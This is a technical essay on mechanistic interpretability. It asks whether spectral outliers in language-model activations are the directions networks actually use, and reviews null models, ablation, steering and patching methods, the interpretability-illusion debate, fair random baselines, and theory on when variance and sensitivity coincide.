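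Without a common noise level, there is no single σ² to estimate. Ettori and colleagues start from the median eigenvalue, then adjust σ² until the Marchenko-Pastur curve best matches the histogram of eigenvalues. In BERT, a 2018 language model, they found that deeper layers had broader, smoother spectra, with a larger share of eigenvalues above the fitted edge. They attribute this to the build-up of task-relevant information, but stronger correlation between tokens or more unequal true variances would produce the same pattern.

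The law can also be a poor approximation when a few samples are much larger than the rest, even though activations are always finite and so formally satisfy the fourth-moment condition. In transformers, the usual cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values at a few tokens, often the first in a text. If one token in a thousand has an activation vector 50 times as long as the others, these rare tokens contribute about 70% of the total squared length. The top eigenvalue of a million-token sample may then depend on only a thousand tokens.

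### With enough data, almost everything is an outlier

Suppose a researcher solves the problem of correlation by taking one token from each of a very large number of documents. As the number of independent samples grows, γ goes to zero and the edge falls to σ². In 4,096 dimensions, the formulas give:

| Independent samples | γ | Edge | Excess variance needed for an outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.20 | 2.11σ² | 45% |
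| 1 million | 0.0041 | 1.13σ² | 6.4% |
| 100 million | 0.000041 | 1.01σ² | 0.64% |

With 100 million samples, a direction whose true variance is 1% above the noise level counts as an outlier. True variances in a trained network surely differ by more than that, so the edge would no longer separate a special group of directions from the rest.

The choice of σ² then determines how many directions count as outliers. If σ² is the median eigenvalue and γ is close to zero, the edge lies just above the median. In a layer with a wide range of variances, close to half of all directions will then be outliers, whatever the network has learned. Ettori and colleagues' curve-fitting step would change that fraction, but only by fitting the spectrum to a shape it doesn't have.

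The edge tests whether there is enough data to distinguish a direction from the others by its variance. This matters when samples are scarce, as they often are in genetics or finance. Someone with access to a language model can generate as many activations as their compute allows. Whether a direction passes therefore depends partly on how many activations they generate, which has no effect on the network's use of the direction.

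Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, makes a related argument about matrices of training updates. Each row holds the change in every parameter during one training step, and a typical matrix has about 10 rows and 100 million columns. Here γ is very large instead of very small, but the effect is similar. Under equal noise, the ten or so nonzero noise eigenvalues would lie within about 0.1% of one another, so very weak signals would stand out. Xu calls the BBP threshold "vacuous" in this setting because every direction passes it. Xu instead looks for the largest gap between successive singular values, which came after the second direction in one small language model and after the third in GPT-2.

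Part of the evidence for this argument is weak. Xu compares the observed singular values, which include noise, with the critical strength of a signal before noise is added. By the paper's formulas, pure noise would exceed that strength about 65-fold, so passing it does not show that all ten directions are signal. The assumption of equal noise also fails for training updates. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (2026), the spread of the supposed noise eigenvalues was hundreds of times what the Marchenko-Pastur law predicts, which the paper attributes to how the optimizer rescales each parameter's updates. The general point still applies to activations. Where the noise band is very narrow, lying outside it is weak evidence that a direction is important.

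### Better null models

A null model describes what the spectrum would look like if the structure being tested for were absent. One option is to assume independent noise with equal variance, but several alternatives keep more of the properties of real activations. The meaning of an outlier depends on which null model is used.

| Null model | What it keeps | What a departure from it shows |
|---|---|---|
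| Permute each coordinate separately across tokens | The values of each coordinate | Coordinates vary together |
| Move whole stretches of text separately for each coordinate | Also how each coordinate changes through a text | Coordinates vary together more than slow changes would produce by chance |
| Untrained network | The text and the architecture | Training changed the variance |
| Generalised Marchenko-Pastur law | A chosen set of unequal true variances | Variance beyond the chosen set |
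| Random eigenvectors | Every eigenvalue | The particular directions matter |

Permuting coordinates is one way to do parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965 using simulated data. In the permutation version, one shuffles each column of the data separately, computes the spectrum, and repeats this several times. The first component counts as real if its eigenvalue exceeds, say, 95% of the top eigenvalues from the shuffled data. One then compares the second component with the second shuffled eigenvalues, and so on until a component fails. This requires no estimate of σ², and the columns may have different variances. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) cites an early comparison of five methods on small simulated data sets, in which parallel analysis was consistently accurate, though about 65% of its errors came from counting too many components.

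Dobriban (2017) proved in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* that parallel analysis finds sufficiently large components. The proof requires that the samples are independent, that each component involves many coordinates, and that γ doesn't go to zero. Simulations showed that the method can miss components when γ does go to zero. Activations can fail all three requirements. Shuffling tokens individually also destroys the correlation between neighbours, which makes the spectrum of the shuffled data too narrow.

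The requirement that components involve many coordinates makes the result of parallel analysis depend on the choice of coordinates. In the residual stream, no coordinate is special, so this choice makes no difference to the network. Parallel analysis detects correlation between coordinates, but if we rotate the activations so that the coordinates are the principal components, they are uncorrelated. Shuffling each coordinate leaves its variance unchanged, so the shuffled spectrum is almost the same as the original, and even a component with 93% of the variance may not pass.

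A dominant component can also hide smaller ones. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) calls this shadowing and notes that existing versions of parallel analysis are sensitive to it. In layer 4 of Pythia-160M, PC1 holds 93% of the variance. If PC1 involves all coordinates about equally, shuffling spreads that variance over all 768 dimensions, and the null eigenvalues then average about fifteen times the mean variance of the other components. Deflated parallel analysis reduces shadowing by removing each large component before testing the next.

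One can allow for correlation between tokens by moving whole stretches of text instead of single tokens. A circular shift moves each coordinate's sequence of values along by a separate random amount, and values that pass the end return at the beginning. This breaks the alignment between coordinates but preserves each coordinate's autocorrelation, except where the original end and beginning meet. Dobriban mentions a similar idea from genetics, a test for genetic association that permutes the data in blocks.

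Shifting within each document leaves the document's average activation unchanged, so the null model keeps any structure shared by the whole document. Cagnetta and Acevedo saw the same effect when they shuffled tokens within passages. The autocorrelation no longer declined with distance, but the plateau remained. A within-document shift therefore tests for coordinates that change together from token to token. A test that also covers differences between documents, such as topic, must take each coordinate from a different, randomly chosen document. Both tests depend on the choice of coordinates.

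An untrained copy of the network, with the same architecture and input text but random weights, still produces activations that are correlated across positions. In the transformer for the artificial language, Cagnetta and Acevedo found that autocorrelation before training was the same at every distance and rose from 0.013 in the first layer to 0.066 in the fourth. Untrained attention averages almost evenly over all earlier tokens, so any two positions share much of their input. Training removed most of this effect. Comparing trained and untrained spectra helps separate what the network learned from what its architecture imposes, but learning can change a direction's variance without making later layers depend on that direction.

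The generalised Marchenko-Pastur law drops the requirement of equal noise. *Tracy-Widom Distribution for the Largest Eigenvalue of Real Sample Covariance Matrices* (2014) explains that if the true variances follow a known distribution, that distribution and the aspect ratio determine the shape of the sample spectrum. It is hard to decide which true variances belong to the noise. Seddik fitted such a law to GPT-2's token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before any processing. The law matched the bulk of the spectrum closely, with a few outliers above it. However, Seddik estimated the true covariance from the same embeddings. With about 65 tokens per dimension, sampling error is small, so a curve based on the observed variances would match them in almost any case.

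Another null model keeps all the eigenvalues but replaces the eigenvectors with random orthogonal directions. It can't test whether an eigenvalue is an outlier, because the spectrum is unchanged. Researchers can instead use it to test whether the real top components have some property, such as close alignment with the direction for a concept, to a greater degree than random directions with the same variances. An experiment on concepts shared between languages used this control. The same comparison could test for causal use if researchers measured how much the network's output changes when they remove a component. The random directions would then show how much of that change comes simply from removing a large amount of variance.

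## What intervention would show that a direction is causal?

To find out whether a network uses a direction, researchers change the activation along it and run the remaining layers. The standard ways of doing this support different claims. In the table, x is the original activation, x′ is an activation from another input, μ is the average activation and v is the direction. The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span a subspace.

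| Intervention | New activation | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | x − (v·x)v | The output depends on the value along v |
| Mean ablation | x − (v·(x − μ))v | The output depends on how that value varies |
| Resampling ablation | x + (v·x′ − v·x)v, with x′ from a random input | The output depends on the value fitting the input |
| Keeping only a subspace | μ + VVᵀ(x − μ) | Variation within the subspace is sufficient |
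| Steering | x + αv | Movement along v can change behaviour |
| Activation patching | x + (v·x′ − v·x)v, with x′ from an input that differs in one variable | The value along v carries that variable |

For a linear readout w·x, mean ablation changes the output by a mean square of λ(w·v)². Resampling doubles this to 2λ(w·v)², because it inserts a wrong value as well as removing the right one. Zero ablation gives

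(λ + (v·μ)²)(w·v)²

Suppose the average value along v is 10 and the variance is 1. Zero ablation then has 101 times the average squared effect of mean ablation, and nearly all of that comes from removing a constant that contains no information about the input. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about whole layers. Later computation may rely on a layer's average output as a fixed offset, so they call zero a "somewhat arbitrary" replacement.

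Ablating a direction tests whether it is necessary, and removing everything outside a subspace tests whether that subspace is sufficient. Neither result implies the other. If two directions carry the same information and later layers can use either, removing one doesn't change the output, even though keeping only one would be enough. If the output depends on a combination of two directions, removing either one disrupts the output, but neither is sufficient alone.

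Steering adds αv to the activations, which changes a linear readout w by α(w·v), regardless of λ. A large effect shows that the network responds to movement along v, but activations may never move that way on real inputs. Patching replaces the component along v with its value from a second real input, so it uses only values that occur in practice. The two inputs differ in a single variable, so patching also tests whether v encodes that variable.

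*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) combines two of these tests in an 80-layer language model. Steering along one direction produced a behaviour the paper calls derailing. Zero-ablating that direction reduced derailing from 21 of 50 test items to 9 in one split of the data, and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction instead gave 19 and 23. The direction therefore accounts for much of the behaviour, but not all of it.

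### From a linear readout to a real network

Let f(x) be the output that the remaining layers compute from x, such as the difference between the scores of two tokens. For a small step ε,

f(x + εv) ≈ f(x) + ε(∇f(x)·v)

where the gradient ∇f(x) is the Jacobian for this single output. The gain w·v becomes ∇f(x)·v. If an activation's value along v is a units above average, mean ablation changes the output by roughly −a(∇f(x)·v). The mean squared change is then the average of a²(∇f(x)·v)². This equals λ times the average squared gain only if a² and the squared gain are uncorrelated.

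The exact change is −a times the average of ∇f·v along the straight path from x to x − av. The approximation uses only the gradient at the start of the path, so it fails if the gradient changes along the way. Suppose a is equally often −1 and 1, and the output is tanh(10a), a steep S-shaped curve. The slope at both values is below one ten-millionth, so the approximation predicts almost no effect. But mean ablation sets a to 0, which moves the output from about −1 or 1 to 0. A network that uses a feature as a yes-or-no switch would behave like this.

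A gradient can also be a good guide over long distances if the computation in between is nearly linear. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone. A few attention heads, which copy information between tokens, determine the name. Makelov and colleagues took the gradient of these heads' preference for one name over the other, and patching along that single direction made the model output the wrong name in 45.1% of cases.

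Ablating a very large outlier leaves the other directions unchanged at that point in the network, but later layers receive them enlarged, because transformers rescale each activation to a standard size before most computations. If one direction holds 93% of an activation's squared length, removing it leaves 7%, and the rescaling then enlarges everything else by √(1/0.07), or nearly fourfold. Some of the resulting damage may come from this enlargement rather than from lost information. Keeping the rescaling factor at its original value during the ablation separates the two effects.

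### Activation plateaus

Small changes to a language model's activations also have little effect on its output, which makes gradients misleading. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated activations near the start of GPT-2 in random directions while keeping their length constant. The model's next-token predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, a flat stretch called an activation plateau. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones had no plateau.

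Training appears to create these flat regions. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found them in trained transformers but not in randomly initialized ones, and their boundaries were sharper in larger models and after more training. A test that uses only small changes could therefore find no effect along a direction that has a large effect once the activation leaves the flat region.

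The right steering strength can also differ between inputs. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) steered models from one language to another. They got more tokens in the target language when they adjusted the strength to push each activation across a boundary than when they used a fixed strength.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, used plateaus to ask whether a model treats certain directions specially. They rotated an activation x by an angle α towards a unit vector d at right angles to it:

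x(α) = cos(α) x + sin(α) |x| d

They recorded the angle at which the change in a late layer passed a threshold, first for two directions separately and then for mixtures of them. Their measure is an exponent p. If p is 2, the model responds to a mixture in the same way as to the two original directions, after allowing for how sensitive it is to each. If p is above 2, a mixture needs a larger angle to pass the threshold.

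In Gemma 2 9B, directions built from pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as gender, had an average p of 2.42. At that value, the fitted formula implies that if the model is equally sensitive to two directions, an even mixture of them must go about 6% further than either alone to have the same effect, measured by the sine of the angle. The top principal components averaged 2.03, the same as random directions, which suggests that the principal components are not the units in which the model computes. But p doesn't measure how sensitive the model is to each direction, so a principal component with a p of 2 could still affect the output strongly.

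### Unnatural activations and compensating layers

Changing an activation along one direction while holding the others fixed can create combinations of values that never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of activations that fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is √2 r from the centre.

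Moving activations outside their natural range is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. It is a problem if it activates a part of the network that real inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small network with two classes of input, A and B, and moved the B activations by the difference between the class averages. The network then classified both B inputs as A, as hoped, but for one of them the whole effect came through a hidden unit that no real input activates.

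An ablation can also miss a causal direction because later layers compensate for its removal. Makelov and colleagues mention backup components in GPT-2 that are normally inactive but take over when another component fails. Later layers may also write the missing information back. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a small Qwen model produced text in which 89% of characters were Chinese. Ablating the language direction in early and middle layers left this share almost unchanged, but ablating it at layer 24 reduced the share to 17.6%. The model may not use the direction in the earlier layers, or later layers may restore it.

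*From Behavior to Mechanism* prevents later layers from restoring its direction by removing it at all 80 layers. This also removes anything those layers newly compute along the direction, so it tests the direction's role in the whole model rather than at one layer. Running both the single-layer and all-layer versions helps tell the explanations apart.

### A patch that works through an inactive pathway

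Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can have exactly the expected effect along a direction that the network does not normally use. Their example is a linear network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with values h = (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The unit h₁ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so it is called causally disconnected. The unit h₂ could affect the output but is always zero, so it is called dormant. Only h₃ carries the signal from the input to the output.

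The direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) lies halfway between h₁ and h₂. Suppose we patch the value along v from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden values are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), so the values along v are 5/√2 and 1/√2. Multiplying their difference by v gives (2, 2, 0), and adding this to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2×2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The difference along v came from h₁, but it changed the output through h₂, while h₃ still held its old value.

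Ablation does not reveal the problem. If the inputs average zero, removing the variation along v turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), which makes the output 0 for every input. So v appears to carry x and to be necessary.

True principal components cannot produce the pure form of this illusion. A dormant direction has zero variance, so it is an eigenvector of the covariance with eigenvalue zero. Eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are orthogonal, so a component with positive variance has no dormant part. In the example, PC1 is (1/√2, 0, 1/√2). This holds only if the components and the patches come from the same kind of input. A direction could be dormant on one task's sentences but active in general text, and a component computed from general text could then include it.

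Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2, using the sentences about Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for the direction that encodes which name comes first. DAS trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect.

They applied DAS to the hidden units of layer 8's MLP and to the residual stream after layer 8. The MLP processes each token separately, and earlier work had found it unimportant for this task. They measured how much each patch reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

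| Patch | MLP hidden units | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space have no effect on its output. Most of the MLP patch's success depended on these dimensions. In the residual stream, the "disconnected" part is what the three attention heads mainly responsible for choosing the name cannot read. Removing it made little difference. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because every update at a token's position passes through it.

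### The replies

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because h₃, the unit that carries the signal in the small network, fails it too. The direction of h₃, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remainder from 5 into 1 raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full effect.

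That result depends on leaving the remainder at its length of about 0.45, but the patching formula requires a direction of length one. With the remainder rescaled to length one, the patch gives 5, the full effect. Rescaling therefore removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues say it would make it larger. The test is still useless in this network, because the remainder of the illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling. The output depends only on movement along (0, 2, 1), so every remainder points in that direction.

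Their broader objection still holds after this correction. Real activations can have a component along directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction can contain a disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues concede that in the small network, rotating the hidden coordinates would make the illusory direction look faithful, but they reply that in GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP with other components that do different jobs.

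The two sides also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues treat as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often contribute to the same signal, and that three with effects of this size would change the answer. In a separate experiment on factual knowledge, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues rightly object that such a direction may not work for any other fact.

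In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how easily patches exploit inactive pathways. They added such pathways to four language models and confirmed that the additions had no effect on any test prompt. On a task about gendered pronouns, 81–100% of the successful patches found by DAS still worked through the three kinds of added pathway that push later units outside their normal range. These patches were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the genuine successes, so checking that a patched activation looks normal is not enough to show that the network uses the patched direction.

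In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on later units being outside their normal range. Liu and Chen's check detected 80–94% of the patches that worked through planted pathways of this kind, but at most 2.6% of those that used unusual combinations of normal values. Pathways that rely on out-of-range values therefore seem rare in these models and tasks, but the study can't be used to estimate how common pathways that rely on unusual combinations are.

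In one test on an unmodified Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, they restricted DAS to directions outside the top principal components and also excluded the direction it had found without restrictions. Patches succeeded in 24–33% of cases, depending on the task, when PC1 was the only component excluded, and in 1–9% when the top 32 were excluded. Most of the signal DAS could use was therefore in the top 32 components. These components were computed from the task's own prompts, which differ in only a few ways, so the result may not extend to components computed from general text.

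### Which random directions make a fair comparison?

Removing or adding almost any direction changes a network's output somewhat, so researchers compare the effect with that of random directions. Most draw these isotropically, meaning every direction is equally likely. For example, *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models along a direction for declining to answer. It found no clear trend with an isotropic random direction, and concluded that the abstention direction's specific orientation is responsible for the effect.

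Isotropic directions are a weak baseline because they mostly miss the directions in which activations vary. In 768 dimensions, an isotropic direction has on average 0.13% of its squared length along PC1. At layer 4 of Pythia-160M, nearly all of its length would be along components that together hold less than 7% of the variance. Heimersheim and Mendel found GPT-2 much less sensitive to isotropic directions than to random directions with the same covariance as real activations.

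They also reported that moving an activation towards another real one changed the output sooner than moving it towards a covariance-matched random one. This seemed to show that the model is especially sensitive to the features in real activations. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, then found a flaw in the comparison. Moving an activation x towards a target t means moving it along t − x, which also removes part of x.

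Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two other activations, x₁ − x₂. At layer 6 of GPT-2, differences between real activations had almost the same effect as differences between covariance-matched random ones, and both had more effect than isotropic directions. Heimersheim has since added a note to the original report that he is less confident in its result on sensitive directions.

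The choice of baseline also affected the conclusions about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). All the SAE features had more effect than isotropic directions, but compared with the covariance-matched baseline, some had more effect and some had less, depending on the type of SAE and how many features it used at a time.

Matching the covariance creates a different problem when the direction under test is a huge outlier. The expected squared length of x₁ − x₂ is divided among the principal components in proportion to their variances. At layer 4 of Pythia-160M, 93% of it would lie along PC1, so most of the "random" directions would be close to PC1. A fair test of PC1 requires first removing the PC1 component from the random directions.

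### What should the comparison hold equal?

Removing an outlier removes more variance than removing a direction in the bulk. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) reports that, across five sets of representations, a direction fitted to labelled texts held 1.63–4.82% of the variance, while random directions averaged 0.049–0.259%. Comparing the removal of one outlier with the removal of one bulk direction is fair for some questions but not for others.

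| Held equal | What a linear readout would compare | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Number of directions | λ(w·v)² | Does losing this direction matter more than losing another? |
| Variance removed | Average of (w·v)², weighted by variance | Does this variance matter more than the same amount elsewhere? |
| Size of the added change | (w·v)² | Is the network more sensitive along this direction? |

Suppose an outlier has variance 100, each bulk direction has variance 1, and all have a gain of 1. Removing the outlier has 100 times the effect of removing one bulk direction, and the same effect as removing 100 of them. Adding one unit along the outlier has the same effect as adding one unit along any bulk direction, so the outlier matters more only because its variance is larger. These results would support the claim that larger outliers matter more, but not that the network treats outliers differently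 from other directions.

Matching on variance is sometimes impossible. At layer 4 of Pythia-160M, the components other than PC1 together hold less than 7% of the variance, so removing all of them would still remove far less than removing PC1. An alternative is to move the outlier's values only part of the way towards their average. Moving them 9% of the way changes the activations by the same mean square as removing PC2 completely, since PC1 has about 126 times PC2's variance and 1/√126 is about 0.09.

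Some studies match their controls on other properties too. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) removed 26 SAE features associated with a model correcting itself after researchers had steered it off topic. As controls, it removed sets of 26 random features that were active as often and as strongly as the chosen ones. Self-correction fell from 3.8% to 2.8% of responses without the chosen features, and rose slightly to 4.2% without the random ones. Controls matched only on the number of features could have included many that were hardly ever active.

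*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) helps readers judge such comparisons by reporting the enrichment of each direction it ablates, which is the variance along the direction divided by the average variance per direction. An isotropic random direction scores about 1. In a small Qwen model, the direction under study scored 2.2 over ordinary tokens. At the first token, however, the squared distance of its value from the average was about 3,250 times the ordinary variance. An ablation that includes the first token is therefore a much larger intervention than the enrichment suggests.

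### A protocol for testing spectral outliers

A convincing test of whether outliers are causal would combine these precautions:

1. **Fix the directions in advance.** Compute the covariance from one set of documents, choose a null model and list the outliers before intervening. Then repeat this on a second set. *From Behavior to Mechanism* fitted its direction on two halves of the data and got a cosine similarity of 0.82. Components with similar eigenvalues can mix, so compare the subspace they span instead of each one separately.
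2. **Predict a specific outcome.** An outlier comes without a label, so use the first documents to form a hypothesis about what it carries, such as the language of the text. Then choose a measure that general damage would be unlikely to move in the predicted direction. In *Steering the Language Axis*, steering towards Chinese raised the share of Chinese characters to 99.4%, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of equal length.
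3. **Intervene on new documents.** Use mean and resampling ablation to test whether the direction is needed, and patch between inputs that differ only in the predicted variable. Ablate at one layer and then at all later layers too. Repeat the ablations with the rescaling factors fixed, and treat the first token separately.
4. **Use several doses.** Remove a quarter, half and all of the variation. Steer in both directions by multiples of √λ, the standard deviation along the direction, and stay within the range that real activations cover. A plateau would show up as a long flat stretch followed by a sudden change.
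5. **Run all three matched comparisons.** Compare each outlier with bulk directions, matched in turn on number, variance removed and size of change. Add differences between random activations, after removing the part along the outlier.
6. **Measure overall loss as well.** The loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so it captures general damage.

If the predicted outcome changes in the predicted way, and the effect grows with the size of the intervention and exceeds that of the controls, the network uses the outlier for that variable. If only the overall loss rises, the network depends on the direction, but the hypothesis about its content is unsupported. If neither changes, the network may not use the outlier, or other directions may carry the same information. Removing several outliers together can help distinguish these possibilities.

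Testing the converse claim, that every causal direction is an outlier, requires the same interventions on the bulk. Removing the whole bulk at once shows whether anything in it matters, whereas a small sample of bulk directions could easily miss an important one. If removal has an effect, a targeted search can then look for the directions responsible.

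## When does theory predict that outliers and causal directions coincide?

The variance along a direction and the network's sensitivity to it are separate quantities, so outliers match causal directions only if training makes both large in the same directions. Mathematicians have proved that this happens in some small networks that learn a single simple target. Other proofs and constructions show how the match fails, especially when a network stores many features at once.

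### One target and one readout

Wang, Wu and Fan (2024), in *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks*, analyzed a network with one hidden layer of N neurons. Its output for an input x is

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x)

where wⱼ holds the weights of neuron j, σ is a nonlinear function, and the numbers aⱼ form a vector a, the readout. The inputs are d-dimensional Gaussian noise. The label y depends on a single direction β, as y = σ*(β·x) plus noise. All the weights start out random. Gradient descent then adjusts the wⱼ for a few steps on n training examples, while a keeps its random starting values.

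In this setting, training adds approximately one term to each neuron's weights:

wⱼ ≈ wⱼ(0) + ηb aⱼg, where g = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ

Here η is the total learning rate and b is the average slope of σ. The vector g is the average of the training inputs weighted by their labels, so it points partly along β.

For an input x, this term adds ηb(g·x)a to the vector of hidden values before σ acts on them. The new variation therefore lies along a, the same vector the readout uses. This happens because, by the chain rule, the error signal at neuron j is proportional to aⱼ, so gradient descent adds new information along the direction to which the output is most sensitive.

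Wang and colleagues proved that if the added term is large enough, the Gram matrix of the activations on new inputs has one outlier eigenvalue, whose eigenvector correlates with the labels of those inputs. Each entry of the Gram matrix is the dot product of the activations for two examples. Up to a constant factor, the matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the activation covariance without mean subtraction. Its eigenvectors have one entry per example instead of one per neuron, and each entry is proportional to that example's value along the matching principal component. An example's value along PC1 therefore carries information about its label.

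For the outlier to appear, the size of the added term must satisfy

ηb √(b*² + (1+ν²)d/n) > (N/d)^(1/4)

where b* is the average slope of σ*, ν² is the variance of the label noise, and σ*(β·x) has variance 1. The added term then stands out from the random starting weights. A further condition ensures that it also stands out from the sampling noise in the test inputs. The proof assumes that N, d and n grow in proportion, that b and b* are not zero, and that σ and σ* have zero average curvature.

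Only the b*² inside the square root comes from the target. The rest comes from the part of g that fits chance patterns in the training sample. If b*² is 0.8 and the labels have no noise, 89% of g's squared length lies along β with ten training examples per dimension, but only 29% does with one example for every two dimensions. But g is longer when data are scarce, so the added term passes the threshold above after less training. The network's output varies with g·x in both cases, so the direction is causal, but with few examples that direction is mostly memorized noise.

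### Deeper networks and other matrices

Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, extended this kind of result to networks of any depth, but without the nonlinear function σ. They also worked with the Gram matrix of activations, on the training inputs. In very wide networks, this matrix starts out equal to K, the Gram matrix of the inputs divided by their dimension. After one step of gradient descent, at layer ℓ it becomes

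K + (η²/n²)(1² + 2² + … + ℓ²) K y yᵀK

where y is now the vector of training labels. Every layer gains one term aligned with the target, and the term is 30 times as large in the fourth layer as in the first.

To find out whether the new term improves prediction, they fitted a new readout to the activations by ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. Its predictions equal the old ones multiplied by a constant of at least 1. Without the penalty, the constant is 1, so the predictions do not change. With the penalty, the larger predictions can help if the inputs already vary strongly along a direction that matters for the task. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, or vary most along an irrelevant one, a readout of the new activations never beats a well-tuned readout of the original ones. A target-aligned outlier can therefore appear in every layer without giving a new readout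 any useful information that the original activations lacked.

The target can depend on more than one direction. In *sparse parity*, for example, the label is the product of a few inputs, each −1 or 1. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) links an outlier in the Gram matrix of the learned activations to the point where neurons collectively align with this product.

Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, predicted when outliers escape from the bulk of a hidden weight matrix during training. Their predictions matched the behavior of networks trained on a target that depends on one direction. Image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, also showed a stable bulk and a few outliers. But training changed the shape of the whole bulk in a classifier for the much larger ImageNet dataset and in six-layer language models.

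Lauditi and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of outputs. Each output contributes its own terms to the weight update, and a language model with 50,000 possible next tokens and 768 dimensions has enough outputs for these terms to affect every direction. The theory of a few isolated spikes therefore does not describe the weights of the models that interpretability researchers most want to understand.

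In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) studied the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. A negative eigenvalue means the loss curves downwards along the eigenvector, so training can reduce the loss by moving that way. Suppose a label depends on two input values, z₁ and z₂, and swapping them doesn't change it. A network can learn the direction z₁ + z₂ within a few steps, but its weights stay nearly orthogonal to z₁ − z₂. With enough training examples per dimension, the Hessian develops a negative outlier whose eigenvector partly aligns with z₁ − z₂.

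For a single neuron learning y = z², the predicted threshold is about 6 examples per dimension, which matched simulations. The best spectral method needs only 0.5 examples per dimension. The proof covers the Hessian after a fixed number of steps, and the simulations support the hypothesis that its outliers drive later learning. When such an outlier appears, it marks a direction the network has yet to learn, so it is not evidence that the network already uses that direction.

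### How training can pair variance with sensitivity

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) gives a conservation law that makes the pairing exact in a very simple network. A linear autoencoder compresses an input x to Ex and rebuilds it as WEx. Under gradient flow, which is training with infinitely small steps, the matrix EEᵀ − WᵀW never changes. For a hidden direction v, this means that

‖Eᵀv‖² − ‖Wv‖²

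stays constant. The first term measures how strongly the encoder writes along v, and the second how strongly the decoder reads from it. If all the weights start close to zero, the two remain nearly equal. When the inputs have variance 1 in every direction, ‖Eᵀv‖² is the variance along v and ‖Wv‖² is the squared gain, so variance equals squared gain. Training of this kind would never produce a network that writes strongly along v but reads from it weakly.

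Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, derived a similar pairing for fully connected layers inside nonlinear networks. Let h be a layer's activation for one input, and let g now be the negative gradient of the loss with respect to h. A training step adds a multiple of g to h. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, shrinks h equally in every direction. Activations therefore spread out along directions where the gradients are large and contract elsewhere. Under the theorem's conditions, these effects balance when

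average of hhᵀ ∝ average of ggᵀ

The squared sensitivity of the loss along each eigenvector is then proportional to the variance of the activations along it. The effect of ablating an eigenvector is roughly this variance times the squared sensitivity, so it grows with the square of the variance. Ablating an outlier with twice the variance of another therefore has about four times the effect.

The theorem requires the network to be at a local minimum, with the covariances of its activations, gradients and weights no longer changing on average. It also assumes that activations and gradients have nearly constant length. Ziyin and colleagues point out that random training batches keep the weights moving, so the conditions can't hold exactly in every direction. They expect the match to be worst in early layers. Stronger weight decay always improved the match in their fully connected networks.

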